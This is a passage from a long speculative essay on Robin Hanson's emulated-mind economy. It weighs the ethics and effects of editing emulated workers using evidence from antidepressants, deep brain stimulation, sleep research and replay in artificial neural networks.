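If this worked on an emulation, a firm could tune millions of settings at once instead of testing separate edits. But the score has to change smoothly as the settings change. Deistler and colleagues averaged the voltage instead of counting firings, and a firm would need an equally smooth substitute for "she found the fraud". An hour of auditing is also 18,000 times as long as the fifth of a second they simulated. They trained networks to do memory and vision tasks, but those networks began without any skill. None of these experiments improved a copy of an already capable animal.

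Deistler and colleagues also found direct evidence of the uncertainty that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. Many different settings reproduced the same voltages throughout a model cell, and the data constrained some of its channels only weakly. Newer work that cites Jaxley still deals with cells and small circuits. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) is about models of human cells, and *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) is about better ways to stimulate nerve tissue. According to Machine Learning for Science (2025), such simulations could eventually let researchers study a drug's effects before giving it to anyone.

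### How far edits could go

Hanson expects edits to stay modest because brains are so complex. He thinks ems would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, and would more probably have weaker inclinations, for example towards art, sex or parenting. He thinks the most deeply entrenched features would last longest, including those that support social life and those that humans share with most other mammals. An em that lost interest in painting could still do its job, but it could not work with anybody without ordinary conversation. In his 1994 essay he pointed out that evolution had left the old parts of the brain largely alone and added new ones around them.

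In *Variations*, a chapter on how the em era would change over time, he also suggests that after a first burst of exploration, the range of possible tweaks would grow slowly and perhaps add little value. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, he writes that, as an alternative to editing, clans might return depressed or lovesick ems to an earlier saved version instead of trying to cure them. He also writes there that almost all ems would be close to the range of human variation.

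Smigrodzki thinks brains are easier to edit than old software. He argues that they consist of separate modules, that they organise themselves from a few principles, and that whole scientific disciplines would have described them in detail by the time ems exist. His example is the brain-machine interface, which moves a limb using a few hundred electrodes and bypasses the cerebellum and the spinal cord. He thinks an em could keep its important memories and attitudes and clear out the rest. Hanson replied that one such case does not show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, and that programmers who try to renew old systems have limited success. Hanson seems right about the interface, because reading out a signal for movement is very different from improving somebody's judgement.

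Other critics do not rely on the brain having modules, because they expect search to find useful edits without anyone understanding the brain. Alexander thinks that within about ten minutes of the start of the em era, ems would adopt an edit that suppresses sexual desire, since a high dose of an existing antidepressant can already do this. Shulman describes a process in which each generation's best copies become the starting point for the next, with no obvious end. He warns that it could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless.

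The disagreement depends largely on whether small gains add up. Hanson's scenario includes 1,000 useful tweaks. At an invented price of $100 a trial, testing every pair of them would cost about $50 million, every set of three about $17 billion, and every set of four about $4 trillion. A firm can avoid most of this cost by adopting the best edit and then looking for the next, but it will miss edits that help only in combination. Hanson's burst will end quickly if most improvements to a brain are edits of that kind, while Shulman's generations could go on for a long time if the gains mostly add up. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, since the experiments on flies and single cells did not try to improve a working mind.

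Hanson's claim that edits stay small is also partly a matter of definition, because it covers only the period before anyone understands brains well enough to make large ones. In 1994 he wrote that people might eventually learn enough about the brain's organisation to modify it substantially, and that "the upload era would have ended" by then. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed could pass through that era in very little calendar time, particularly if Alexander is right about how much easier brain research would become.

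### The copies that fail

Hanson wrote in 1994 that early models, even before any editing, would probably go mad or attempt suicide if they had an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He did not advocate experimenting with crude changes to the mind, but thought that if such changes worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them".

The first round of the invented trial starts a million copies for an hour each. If half of the 10,000 edits made the copies ill, which is less than Shulman expects, the round would contain 500,000 hours of illness, or 57 years, in pursuit of a 2% gain. The firm could reduce this by first starting one copy with each edit and dropping the edits that made a copy obviously unwell. That would cut the total to about 5,000 hours, and since it also saves money, most firms would probably do it. But it would miss any copy whose suffering doesn't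 show. An edit might leave the auditor terrified but perfectly accurate, and a firm that scored only her accuracy would count it as a success.

A healthy spur may lose something when her employer ends her, but deletion may be a mercy for a failed copy in the middle of a psychosis. The person who wronged that copy is whoever started her in that condition.

The auditor's earlier agreement may not justify the experiments, because the edited copy may no longer be able to ask to stop, whereas a volunteer in a drug trial can usually withdraw if the drug makes her ill. The auditor who signed the form will remember none of the experiments. Alexander worries that an em economy could ignore the moral horror of 99% of people by copying the 1% who don't mind. Firms would then always have willing subjects because they had selected people who would agree.

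An employer who defends the em economy by saying its workers are happy can't consistently deny that anyone suffers in these trials by doubting, as Caplan does, that simulations are conscious. His evidence that the workers are happy is that they say so and act that way, and a failed copy who begs him to stop gives him the same kind of evidence of suffering.

Secrecy would add to the number of failures. Shulman notes that a firm has to earn back the cost of its experiments, which gives it a reason to keep the results from rivals, who will then repeat the same harmful trials. A public register of failed edits would spare some copies from these trials, but not all, because an edit that drives one person mad might be harmless or useful in another, and a firm selling a different mind would still want to try it.

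## What antidepressants and brain stimulation do to a person's sense of self

Nobody can yet ask an emulation how an edit feels. The closest evidence comes from patients treated with drugs or implanted electrodes, which the simplest edits would imitate. Some of these patients have said that treatment turned them into somebody else, while others have said that they finally felt like themselves.

### Tess and Prozac

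The best-known of these patients is a woman whom the psychiatrist Peter Kramer calls Tess in *Listening to Prozac* (1993). She was the eldest of ten children in the poorest housing project in her city, and she suffered physical and sexual abuse. When she was twelve, her father died and her mother fell into a depression that never lifted. Tess ran the family and eventually steered all nine siblings into stable jobs and marriages. As an adult she became known for turning round struggling companies. But she had a loveless marriage and then a series of affairs with abusive married men, and in her early thirties she became clinically depressed.

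Kramer first prescribed imipramine, the oldest antidepressant available. After a month Tess was sleeping and eating normally, and she told him, "I am myself again." By the usual criteria she had recovered. But a difficult union negotiation rattled her, and she sobbed whenever Kramer mentioned the last of the married men, so he suspected some of the depression remained. When Prozac came on the market, he prescribed it to return her to how she had been before her illness.

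The drug did more than that. Within two weeks Tess was no longer weary, and she now felt she had been depressed all her life. She soon had three dates a weekend. She stopped taking the union's attacks personally, became a firmer manager and got a substantial pay rise. Some old friends drifted away, and she compared being with them to being sober at a party where everyone else is drunk. She also moved farther away from her mother than she had ever lived before. After about nine months she stopped the drug.

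The Los Angeles Times (1993) described Tess as demanding Prozac back once Kramer had weaned her off it. In Kramer's book, she first did well without it for about eight months, although she felt less sharp and less carefree. Then, during new union talks, she told Kramer, "I'm not myself." He doubted that she was depressed and suspected that he would be treating her sensitivity to conflict and to other people's needs, but he wrote the prescription, and her confidence returned.

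Kramer's patient Tess used nearly the same words to describe two different versions of herself. When she was taking imipramine, "myself" meant the person she had been before the depression. Two years later, it meant the person she had been for only nine months, and only while taking a drug. Kramer believed that a substantial minority of his patients changed as she did, but this was his impression as a clinician, not a count.

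Prozac made Tess steadier in conflict and less burdened by family duties, and her employer rewarded the change. Kramer acknowledges that her guilty watchfulness over her mother, which the drug helped to weaken, could count as a virtue. An engineer tuning an emulated manager for output would have made much the same change without noticing the possible loss.

### Finding oneself and making oneself

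Philosophers have argued about such cases using two ideals of authenticity, or being true to oneself. Under the first, a person already has a self, formed by her birth and history, which she should find and not betray. The best-known statement of this ideal is by the bioethicist Carl Elliott. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, quotes his examples of bad faith: discarding one's Jewishness, or moving to the city and forgetting "the folks back on the farm". Tess's move away from her mother resembles the second example.

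Elliott sees this ideal as part of a struggle in American life between accepting who one is and trying to change it. He worries about altering a person's most fundamental characteristics. In a later article, *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self*, he suggests that people are often less uneasy about the technologies than about the desires those technologies express. In Tess's case, this shifts attention from the pill to the job, and to why anyone should need to feel invulnerable to do it.

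The other ideal is that people make themselves. The philosopher David DeGrazia defended it in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), arguing that a self is not merely something to be discovered. A woman who decides that she wants to be bolder, and takes a drug to become so, can therefore be true to herself while she changes. In a 2005 article, he also argues against the fear of "turning into someone else", a phrase from the US President's Council on Bioethics, by separating two meanings of identity. Numerical identity is being one and the same individual over time. Narrative identity is a person's conception of herself, including her central values, her life story and the people and roles she identifies with.

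DeGrazia thinks the fear often rests on two premises, that a technology alters someone's identity and that altering someone's identity is highly problematic. The first is true of narrative identity, since Tess came to see herself differently. The second is obviously true only of numerical identity, since destroying a woman and replacing her with someone else would be terrible. But Tess remembered her whole life before Prozac and kept most of her intentions, so on any standard theory she survived. The argument therefore fails unless changing a self-conception is itself wrong, and DeGrazia doesn't see why it would be if the person freely agrees.

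This reassurance is weaker for an emulation. DeGrazia favours the biological view of numerical identity, on which a person continues as long as her organism lives, so a drug could end her only by killing her. An emulation has no living organism. On a psychological view, the edited auditor continues the life of the unedited one, but so do her unedited copies, and they can't all be the same individual. Her narrative identity is easier to trace, because each copy has a life story and can say whether the edit belongs in it.

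Huang (2015) objects that DeGrazia asks too little of the person who agrees, because he neglects rationality and the capacity for self-correction, and that authenticity can't rest on identity or subjective preference alone. The bioethicist Erik Parens argued in *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005) that critics and supporters of enhancement share the ideal of authenticity but understand it differently. Critics tend to be grateful for the self they were given, while supporters admire the human capacity to create one.

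In his later book, *Shaping Our Selves*, Parens recommends "binocularity", which means looking at a change through each view in turn. Nobody can use both views at once, and the switching has to stop when it is time to act, according to the British Society for Literature and Science's review, *Parens, Erik, Shaping Our Selves* (2017). Metapsychology's review, *Shaping Our Selves*, explains that this approach gives no universal answer, because the same drug might make one person more authentic and another less. That is sensible advice for a doctor treating one patient, but an employer choosing a saved state for 10,000 posts makes a single decision for all 10,000 copies.

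### What trials of antidepressants found

A case like Tess's can't show whether a drug changes personality directly or whether people become more outgoing because they are no longer depressed. Tony Tang and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2009. They gave 120 depressed patients paroxetine, a drug of the same type as Prozac, 60 a placebo and 60 cognitive therapy, and measured their extraversion and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. Neuroticism changed 6.8 times as much on paroxetine as in placebo patients whose mood improved equally, and extraversion changed 3.5 times as much. The changes should have been equal if personality improved only because depression lifted.

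In *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo after the analysis adjusted for three measures of psychological symptoms together (p = .01). But the fall in neuroticism could not fully explain the improvement on two of those measures, so the drug did not work only by changing personality.

People who are not ill may respond differently. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* reports a trial that gave a related drug to healthy close relatives of depressed patients and found no major direct effect on their neuroticism. None of them had high neuroticism at the start, so there was less to reduce. In Hanson's economy, firms would already have chosen emotionally steady people to copy, so an edit modelled on such a drug might do little for their copies and might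 not produce the gains that Tess's employer saw.

Another comparison, *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, followed depressed patients for six weeks. Neuroticism scores fell by 0.38 on escitalopram and by 0.63 on therapy combined with psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms. Impulsivity fell and openness rose in both groups. No group received only a placebo, so some of this change may have come from recovery or from the patients' hopes for the treatment.

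For some patients, this calm comes with a loss of feeling. When Guy Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 669 people on antidepressants in 2017, 46% reported emotional blunting, a dulling of both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Depression can also cause numbness, so the survey can't show how much of the blunting came from the drugs. Christelle Langley and colleagues avoided that problem in 2023 by giving escitalopram or a placebo to 66 healthy volunteers for at least three weeks. Volunteers on the drug responded less to rewards and penalties when learning a task. An auditor who finds a client's anger easier to bear may also take less pleasure in catching a fraud, and she may not connect the two changes.

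### Electrodes deep in the brain

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in a small region of the brain and connects them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest, which sends a weak current through them. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and also for epilepsy. Its main psychiatric use is for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and it remains experimental for depression and anorexia. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) notes that nobody is sure how it works. One hypothesis is that the current silences the neurons around the electrode, as destroying them would, but only while it flows.

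Brain stimulation surgery can succeed and still leave a patient unhappy. Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 patients before stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a brain region involved in movement, and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved much better, their quality of life rose, and their cognition did not change significantly on tests, but their social adjustment did not improve. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working before the operation returned to work. In interviews, some patients described trouble with how they saw themselves and their bodies.

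The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these marriages would have been in trouble anyway. The trouble also doesn't mean that the stimulation damaged anyone's personality. Schüpbach and colleagues write of helping patients cope with "the sudden changes in their existence". If a husband has needed his wife's help for ten years and suddenly doesn't, their marriage changes even if his character stays the same.

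In another case, stimulation clearly did alter the patient's mental state. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease, three years after his operation. Stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement came back, but he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that left him both clear-minded and able to move. When they asked him to choose, with the stimulation off and while he was competent to decide, he chose to live on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move, rather than in a nursing home with a clear mind.

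### How common such changes are

In 2018, Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists had inflated a "bubble" of claims about stimulation and personality on very little evidence. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*. They agreed that claims should match the evidence, but doubted that the trials Gilbert's group wanted could settle whether stimulation directly causes personality changes. A trial that compares average scores can miss large changes in opposite directions. If ten patients in a hundred became far more impulsive, ten became far more apathetic and the rest stayed the same, the average would hardly move. Both kinds of change occur. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions patients who developed hypersexuality and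 others who became apathetic.

Later reviews have not settled whether deep brain stimulation changes personality. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of randomised trials among the general weaknesses of the research. The effects of stimulation are also hard to isolate because the disease progresses during a study, and after surgery patients often cut back on dopamine drugs, which can themselves cause compulsive behaviour. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* adds that researchers have no agreed definition of personality. *Becoming more oneself?* discusses one that includes low-level sensory and motor states, so curing a tremor would by definition change a patient's personality.

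Gilbert's group seems right that nobody knows how often stimulation changes a person. But the man on the psychiatric ward, whose mania came and went with the current, shows that it can. The causes would be much less uncertain for an emulation, because a firm could compare the edited auditor with a reference copy, an unedited version started from the same saved state. In a clan with a million working copies, one reference copy would add a millionth to the cost. The comparison would show only how the edit altered one copy's life, and the next copy might have responded differently. It also would not establish which differences count as a change of personality.

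Patients and doctors cared less about definitions than about four practical questions: whether the changed person approved, whether anyone could undo the change, who controlled it, and how it fit with the person's earlier life. All four apply differently to a mind that an employer can copy and restore.

### Approval by the person who changed

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that almost everyone revises their self-image at some point, for example after a divorce or bereavement. They judge a change in a patient's self-image by whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating, and by that test Tess's treatment was a success.

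The test fails when the change also affects the patient's judgement of it. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two patients whose movement improved dramatically and who had no complaints. Their families reported harmful behaviour, but the patients did not notice that their mood was abnormal until doctors investigated and adjusted the current. Meier and D'Sa observe that such patients often fit the effects of stimulation into a story that makes sense to them.

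Meier and D'Sa propose asking a patient about any important treatment twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. If the answers differ, the doctor could follow the answer she gave in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest. The doctor could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state, or redesign the options until she chooses the same one in both states. Showing her the reasons probably gives the most detailed picture, but it takes time, and she remembers her first answer when she gives the second. The stimulator is always either on or off, so she never has a neutral position from which to judge between her answers.

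An emulation would remove some of these difficulties. The employer could start two copies of the auditor from one saved state, edit one of them, and ask both the same question at the same moment. Neither would remember the other's answer, and they could then debate their answers. But neither copy would be neutral, and it is hard to say whose view should prevail. The case of the man with Parkinson's disease favours the unedited copy, because he chose when his judgement was sound, but Tess's case favours the edited one, because before Prozac she had almost no idea what it was like to feel rested.

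An employer could also manufacture approval more easily, just as he could select spurs who don't mind deletion. If he adopts the edit whose copies complain least, that edit may suit the auditor best, or it may have weakened her ability to object. Asking her unedited copies what they think of the edited one would help, if they can watch her for long enough and the employer listens.

### Undoing the change

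Deep brain stimulation is only partly reversible, though doctors often describe it as reversible and prefer it to destroying brain tissue for that reason. The electrodes leave scars, and long stimulation may cause lasting changes in the surrounding cells. *Persistence of mania after cessation of stimulation following subthalamic deep brain stimulation* (2018) reports mania that continued after the current stopped. Pugh examines this evidence in *No going back?* (2019), and in a short statement, *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery* (2019), he concludes that stimulation is still reversible in a sense that matters morally when the alternative is a surgical lesion. Even if all the physical effects could be reversed, patients would still remember what they experienced during stimulation.

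An engineer could undo an edit in two ways. The first is to set the altered numbers back to their old values and let the auditor carry on. This resembles switching off a brain stimulator, because the auditor would keep her memories and any habits and connections she formed under the edit. The second is to load the state saved before the edit, which would delete every change in her mind since then.

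Tess's case shows what a person would lose under the second method, reloading an earlier state. During her nine months on Prozac she became more forgiving about her childhood and gave her mother a birthday party, and some of this outlasted the drug. Reloading would have erased that too. An emulation running at high speed would quickly lose much more. If a panel of biological doctors spent a week reviewing an edit to a fast emulated auditor, she would have lived 19 years by the time they told her employer to reverse it. Loading the old state would then seem more like replacing her with her younger self than ending a treatment.

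### Who holds the controls

Tess could stop taking her pills whenever she liked, but Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert note that patients with electrodes have less control because they depend largely on a doctor for the settings. Some of the device's developers also worry about the power other people have over it. In interviews for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, a study of stimulators that adjust themselves to brain activity, one researcher feared that someone could manipulate a patient's personality "either inadvertently or maliciously".

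Medicine limits this power by custom and law. Meier and D'Sa insist that doctors may inform and recommend but may never make a competent patient change her settings. An emulated auditor would have no such protection unless somebody built it. Anyone who can write to the file that holds her brain can change her, and she might not know. Her employer could give her a switch for each edit, which would restore most of what Tess had, but anyone with an older saved state could start a copy of her without the switches.

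Competition would make the choice to switch an edit off even less free. Kramer (2009) wrote that the ethical concerns about enhancing healthy people "center on the issues of competition and implicit coercion". Tess could have kept her job without Prozac, though perhaps not her pay rise. An auditor who turned off an edit worth 5% of her output would lose her job to a copy who left it on, so she might be free to choose only until the next round of hiring.

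### Fit with the earlier life

A change can also feel right or wrong because of what came before it. Glannon (2026) argues that stimulation can restore an identity that Parkinson's disease has disrupted. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, a change in the person may be part of the recovery. According to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, patients whose obsessive thoughts recede can act more in keeping with their own desires. By contrast, the couples in Schüpbach's study had trouble because one partner had changed but the arrangements between them had not.

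Little of this applies to a spur who meets nobody who knew her. A copy who runs for years would face all of it, and more suddenly than any patient, because she would remember an unedited life that ended a moment ago. Her employer could shorten the adjustment by letting one edited copy adapt for two subjective years, saving her, and starting all the others from that state. He would pay for the adjustment only once, but every later copy would inherit whatever the first had settled with her family and her past, which could include a divorce.

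The edited auditor could also meet an unedited copy of herself who shares her memories up to the day of the edit, and each could see what the other had lost. No patient has been able to make that comparison, and Tess could only guess what she would have been like without Prozac.

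## Removing sleep and boredom

The patients in those cases took drugs or had operations because something was wrong with them. An employer would also have reasons to edit parts of a mind that work properly. An emulated auditor who sleeps eight hours in every 24 uses a third of her computing for sleep, and boredom distracts her from the accounts for part of the remaining time. The harm from removing either would depend on what it does for her.

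### Two weeks of short nights

The crudest way to cut sleep would be to leave the auditor's brain alone and wake her earlier. *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen et al., 2003) reports a test of this on 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. Of these, 35 spent either eight, six or four hours a night in bed for 14 nights, and the other 13 went three days without sleep.

The volunteers who slept six hours or less a night got steadily worse at tests of attention and working memory, until they were as impaired as people who had missed up to two whole nights of sleep. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the six-hour group ended about as impaired as people who had missed one night. The volunteers were largely unaware of this and reported feeling only slightly sleepy while their results kept falling.

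Across all the groups, lapses of attention increased with the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. By a rough calculation (not from the paper), someone who is awake for 18 hours a day builds up 2.16 excess hours daily, or about 30 in two weeks. Someone who misses one night's sleep and stays up until the next bedtime is awake for 40 hours, about 24 of them in excess. The test results for these two patterns were similar, as the totals would suggest.

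An employer who shortened the auditor's nights would therefore gradually lose output, and couldn't detect the loss by asking her. But the volunteers had a normal need for sleep that went unmet, so their results don't show what would happen to a mind whose need an engineer had reduced.

### Why brains sleep

Panchin and Kovalzon (2021) consider in *Total Wake* whether sleep does some vital job that a brain can't do while awake, or whether it evolved because an animal that lies still for part of the day saves energy and stays out of danger. If the second explanation is right, an engineer could switch off the system that generates sleep without doing harm.

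Some cases favour the second possibility. The French sleep researcher Michel Jouvet described a man with Morvan syndrome, a very rare disease, who did not sleep for about four months while doctors continuously recorded his brain activity. He read newspapers, made plans and won at cards, although he hallucinated for a few minutes each night. Another man, who had a shrapnel wound in his brainstem, had only about six minutes a night of REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming. He became a lawyer and a painter. Researchers also filmed 1,366 fruit flies and found three that slept for 15 minutes a day or less.

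However, rats died when Allan Rechtschaffen's group kept them awake for long periods. Pigeons survived the same treatment, and nobody has replicated the result in other mammals. Jouvet's patient is also weak evidence on his own, because the roughly 20 published cases of Morvan syndrome with disturbed sleep do not match Jouvet's description of him. His winning at cards doesn't show that he could have learned a new profession.

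According to most theories, the main function of sleep is learning. On one account, the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, quickly records the day's experiences and replays them during sleep. The cortex learns from the replay and gradually builds lasting knowledge. *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (I)* (2013) contrasts this account, in which sleep strengthens connections in the cortex, with one in which sleep mainly weakens them.

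Tononi and Cirelli (2012) defend the second account, the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, in *Time to Be SHY?*. Learning while awake tends to strengthen synapses, the connections between neurons. If nothing reversed this, synapses would use more and more energy and eventually be unable to record anything new. Sleep scales them down again, which makes it "the price we pay for plasticity". Suppose strengths run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, and each day adds 0.05 on average. After ten days without sleep, the average synapse would be at its maximum. If sleep instead multiplied every strength by 0.91 each night, the average would return to 0.5. A synapse that learning had raised to 0.8 would fall to 0.73, still well above the average.

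Frank (2012), in *Erasing Synapses in Sleep*, calls the hypothesis that sleep scales down synapses elegant, but finds its mechanisms mysterious and its practical importance unproven. If the hypothesis is right, an emulation would need only some of the effects of this scaling. It would not need the savings in energy and space, because a computer uses the same amount of memory to store a strong synapse as a weak one. But an emulation that copied how synapses learn would also copy their limits, and without scaling it would still run out of room for new learning.

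### Sleep in artificial networks

Researchers can add a sleep-like phase to an artificial neural network or leave it out, which they can't do so cleanly with a person. These networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new task overwrites an old one. In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks* (2022), Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. At the end it was right only 19% of the time, roughly what it would score if it recognised only the last two digits.

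They then added a sleep phase after each pair. The network received random noise in place of images, with each pixel lit about as often as it had been on average during training. The connection between two neurons grew stronger if the first fired and then the second did, and weakened if the second fired while the first was silent. The network received no old digits during sleep, so whatever it replayed came from its own connections.

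After the sleep phase, accuracy rose to 48% on digits, and from 19% to 45% on a set of small photographs. The same network reached 98% and 72% when it learned everything at once, so sleep recovered only part of the loss. In a simpler version of the experiment, the sleep phase worked by weakening connections that let old images activate the neurons for new ones. This resembles the process described by the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, although the network also reactivated old memories, which fits the replay account.

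Two methods also helped without sleep. One, which limits how new learning can change the connections, scored 77% on the digits but only 34% on the photographs. The other, which stores 0.75% of the old images and mixes them into later training, scored 80% on the digits, and adding sleep raised that to 86%.

Later work has extended the idea to networks more like a brain. *Phasor Agents* (2026) describes two such projects from 2025: Kubo and colleagues used sleep phases in networks with looped connections, and Baradaran and colleagues gave a network of spiking neurons a day-night cycle. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) compare current language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. They propose a stage that moves recent learning into more stable parts of the network, and a "dreaming" stage in which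 the model practises on examples it generates.

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a way to reduce forgetting without replaying earlier tasks. Kim and Choi taught a language model with eight billion parameters eight tasks in turn. With ordinary training, it answered 97.5% of the first task's questions correctly just after learning that task, and none after learning the next. Their method pauses after each task, rereads that task's data, and records which changes to the network would disturb what it has just learned. Later training avoids those changes. Average accuracy at the end was 77% with the method and 38% without it. In a smaller model, skipping the pause after one task lowered accuracy on that task by 32 percentage points and on the older ones by 2.5.

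A network that keeps learning needs some protection for what it already knows, but that protection doesn't have to be sleep. This helps an engineer who builds a network from scratch more than one who edits the auditor. A faithful copy of her brain would protect its memories the way the brain does, probably at least partly through sleep. Hanson's engineers wouldn't understand how her memories are stored well enough to replace that protection.

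### People who need less sleep

Some families seem to manage on four to six hours of sleep a night and feel well rested. Panchin and Kovalzon review three gene variants linked to this trait. Two carriers of a DEC2 variant slept 6.25 hours on average, carriers of an ADRB1 variant slept four to six hours, and two carriers of an NPSR1 variant needed 5.5 and 4.3 hours. Mice given the ADRB1 variant slept about 55 minutes less than other mice, and mice given the NPSR1 variant slept about 71 minutes less.

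The variants may shorten sleep less than they seem to in these families. *The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants* (2022) looked for carriers of variants in DEC2, ADRB1 and another gene among volunteers in UK Biobank, a large health database. The 149 carriers did not report unusually short sleep. The 69 with the ADRB1 variant slept 7.1 hours on average, compared with 7.2 for everyone else. Researchers had picked the original families for their short sleep, so other genes may have contributed to it. Copying one variant into the auditor might not shorten her sleep.

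An employer could avoid the problem by scanning a short sleeper, without needing to know why she sleeps so little. A worker who sleeps five hours a day instead of eight is awake for 19 hours instead of 16, which is 19% more waking time for the same amount of computing. That is almost four times the 5% advantage that could decide which mind gets a job.

Short sleepers may still get the full benefit of sleep, though. *The new science of sleep* (2024) describes a pair of twins, one of whom carried the DEC2 variant and slept less. That twin had more of the slow brain waves typical of deep sleep, which may mean that their deep sleep was more efficient. If so, short sleepers show that a brain can get the benefits of sleep in less time, which is a more modest goal than eliminating sleep.

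### What an emulation could drop

An emulation doesn't need sleep to rest its muscles or regulate its immune system, because it has neither. In living people, deep sleep also helps to wash waste out of the brain, but a model that leaves out the waste doesn't need this. A faithful model may still need the parts of sleep that support learning, because it would learn by the same rules as the brain it copied.

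The auditor would also still get sleepy. Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex review, expects ems to need sleep because the need is built into the brain. An engineer might stop her sleepiness by holding the model's adenosine, a chemical that builds up during waking hours, at its morning level. This could repeat the problem in Van Dongen's experiment, since the auditor would feel fresh but miss whatever sleep does for the mind. She might learn a new tax code and do well on a test an hour later, but a month later have forgotten some of the old one.

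Spurs that run for only an hour don't need to sleep. If one long-lived auditor sleeps for eight hours and then supplies a thousand copies that each work for an hour, her sleep adds 0.8% to the cost of the work. Editing out sleep would save the employer less than 1%, at some risk to the auditor, the one copy who has to keep learning.

### What boredom is for

In 2013, the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that mental effort feels unpleasant because of its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up. Attention is limited, so an auditor checking invoices can't also plan a new method. In their account, her brain keeps comparing the value of checking invoices with the value of the best alternative. As the alternative becomes relatively more valuable, the invoices feel more tedious and she is more inclined to stop.

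The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou sees a similar function in boredom. A person feels bored when her present activity doesn't satisfy her goals, and the feeling pushes her to look for one that might. Someone who never felt bored could stay for years in a job or a marriage that gave her nothing. In the same way, people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing.

Timothy Wilson and colleagues showed in 2014 how strongly boredom can push people to act. They left people alone in a room for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think, or press a button that gave them an electric shock. Everyone had tried the shock beforehand, and 42 had said they would pay to avoid another one. Of those 42, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times.

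Some of Wilson's volunteers may have pressed the button out of curiosity. But in 2016 Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues found that people gave themselves more and stronger shocks during a monotonous film than during a sad or neutral one, and curiosity should have been about the same in all three groups. A fast emulation would be in the position of Wilson's volunteers whenever she waited for a slower program to answer. Her employer could prevent this without editing her by pausing her until the answer arrived, which would also save money.

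Copying changes the trade-off in Kurzban's account. While a human auditor checks invoices, there may be nobody left to write the training manual, but an emulated auditor's employer can start another copy of her to write it. Her boredom would still push her towards the manual, as if nobody else could write it.

Boredom can also help a worker notice that a task is pointless. Suppose a client installs software that makes one of the auditor's checks unnecessary. A bored auditor is likely to ask why she is still doing it, while one who feels no boredom may carry on. If the check takes three minutes of every hour, she and each of her copies waste 5% of their time, which would roughly cancel a 5% gain from lowering her boredom.

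### Breaks and wandering minds

Alexander worries that em workers will be unable to let their minds drift on the job, perhaps because simulated stimulants keep them focused. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates how useful human habits are. He argues that breaks aren't only about motivation, since they raise productivity even in well-motivated workers. A wandering mind takes time from the current task but helps to find hidden problems and opportunities, and people who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist, is the sort of worker an em economy would want to copy unchanged.

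Hanson is probably right about a single worker, but a clan could divide the labour. If 1,000 copies follow the same procedure, ten could keep their ordinary boredom and look for better methods, which the other 990 could then adopt. This would not work for problems hidden in one client's accounts. Only the auditor working on those accounts can notice that two suppliers share an address, and she may notice it only because her attention has drifted from the column she was adding. Employers would therefore lose least by reducing boredom in work where every case is alike.

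### Repeating one best experience for ever

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks losing boredom could ruin the future. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind with almost every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over. That mind replays one excellent experience until the end of time. He argues that human boredom is one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce, so most possible minds would not share it.

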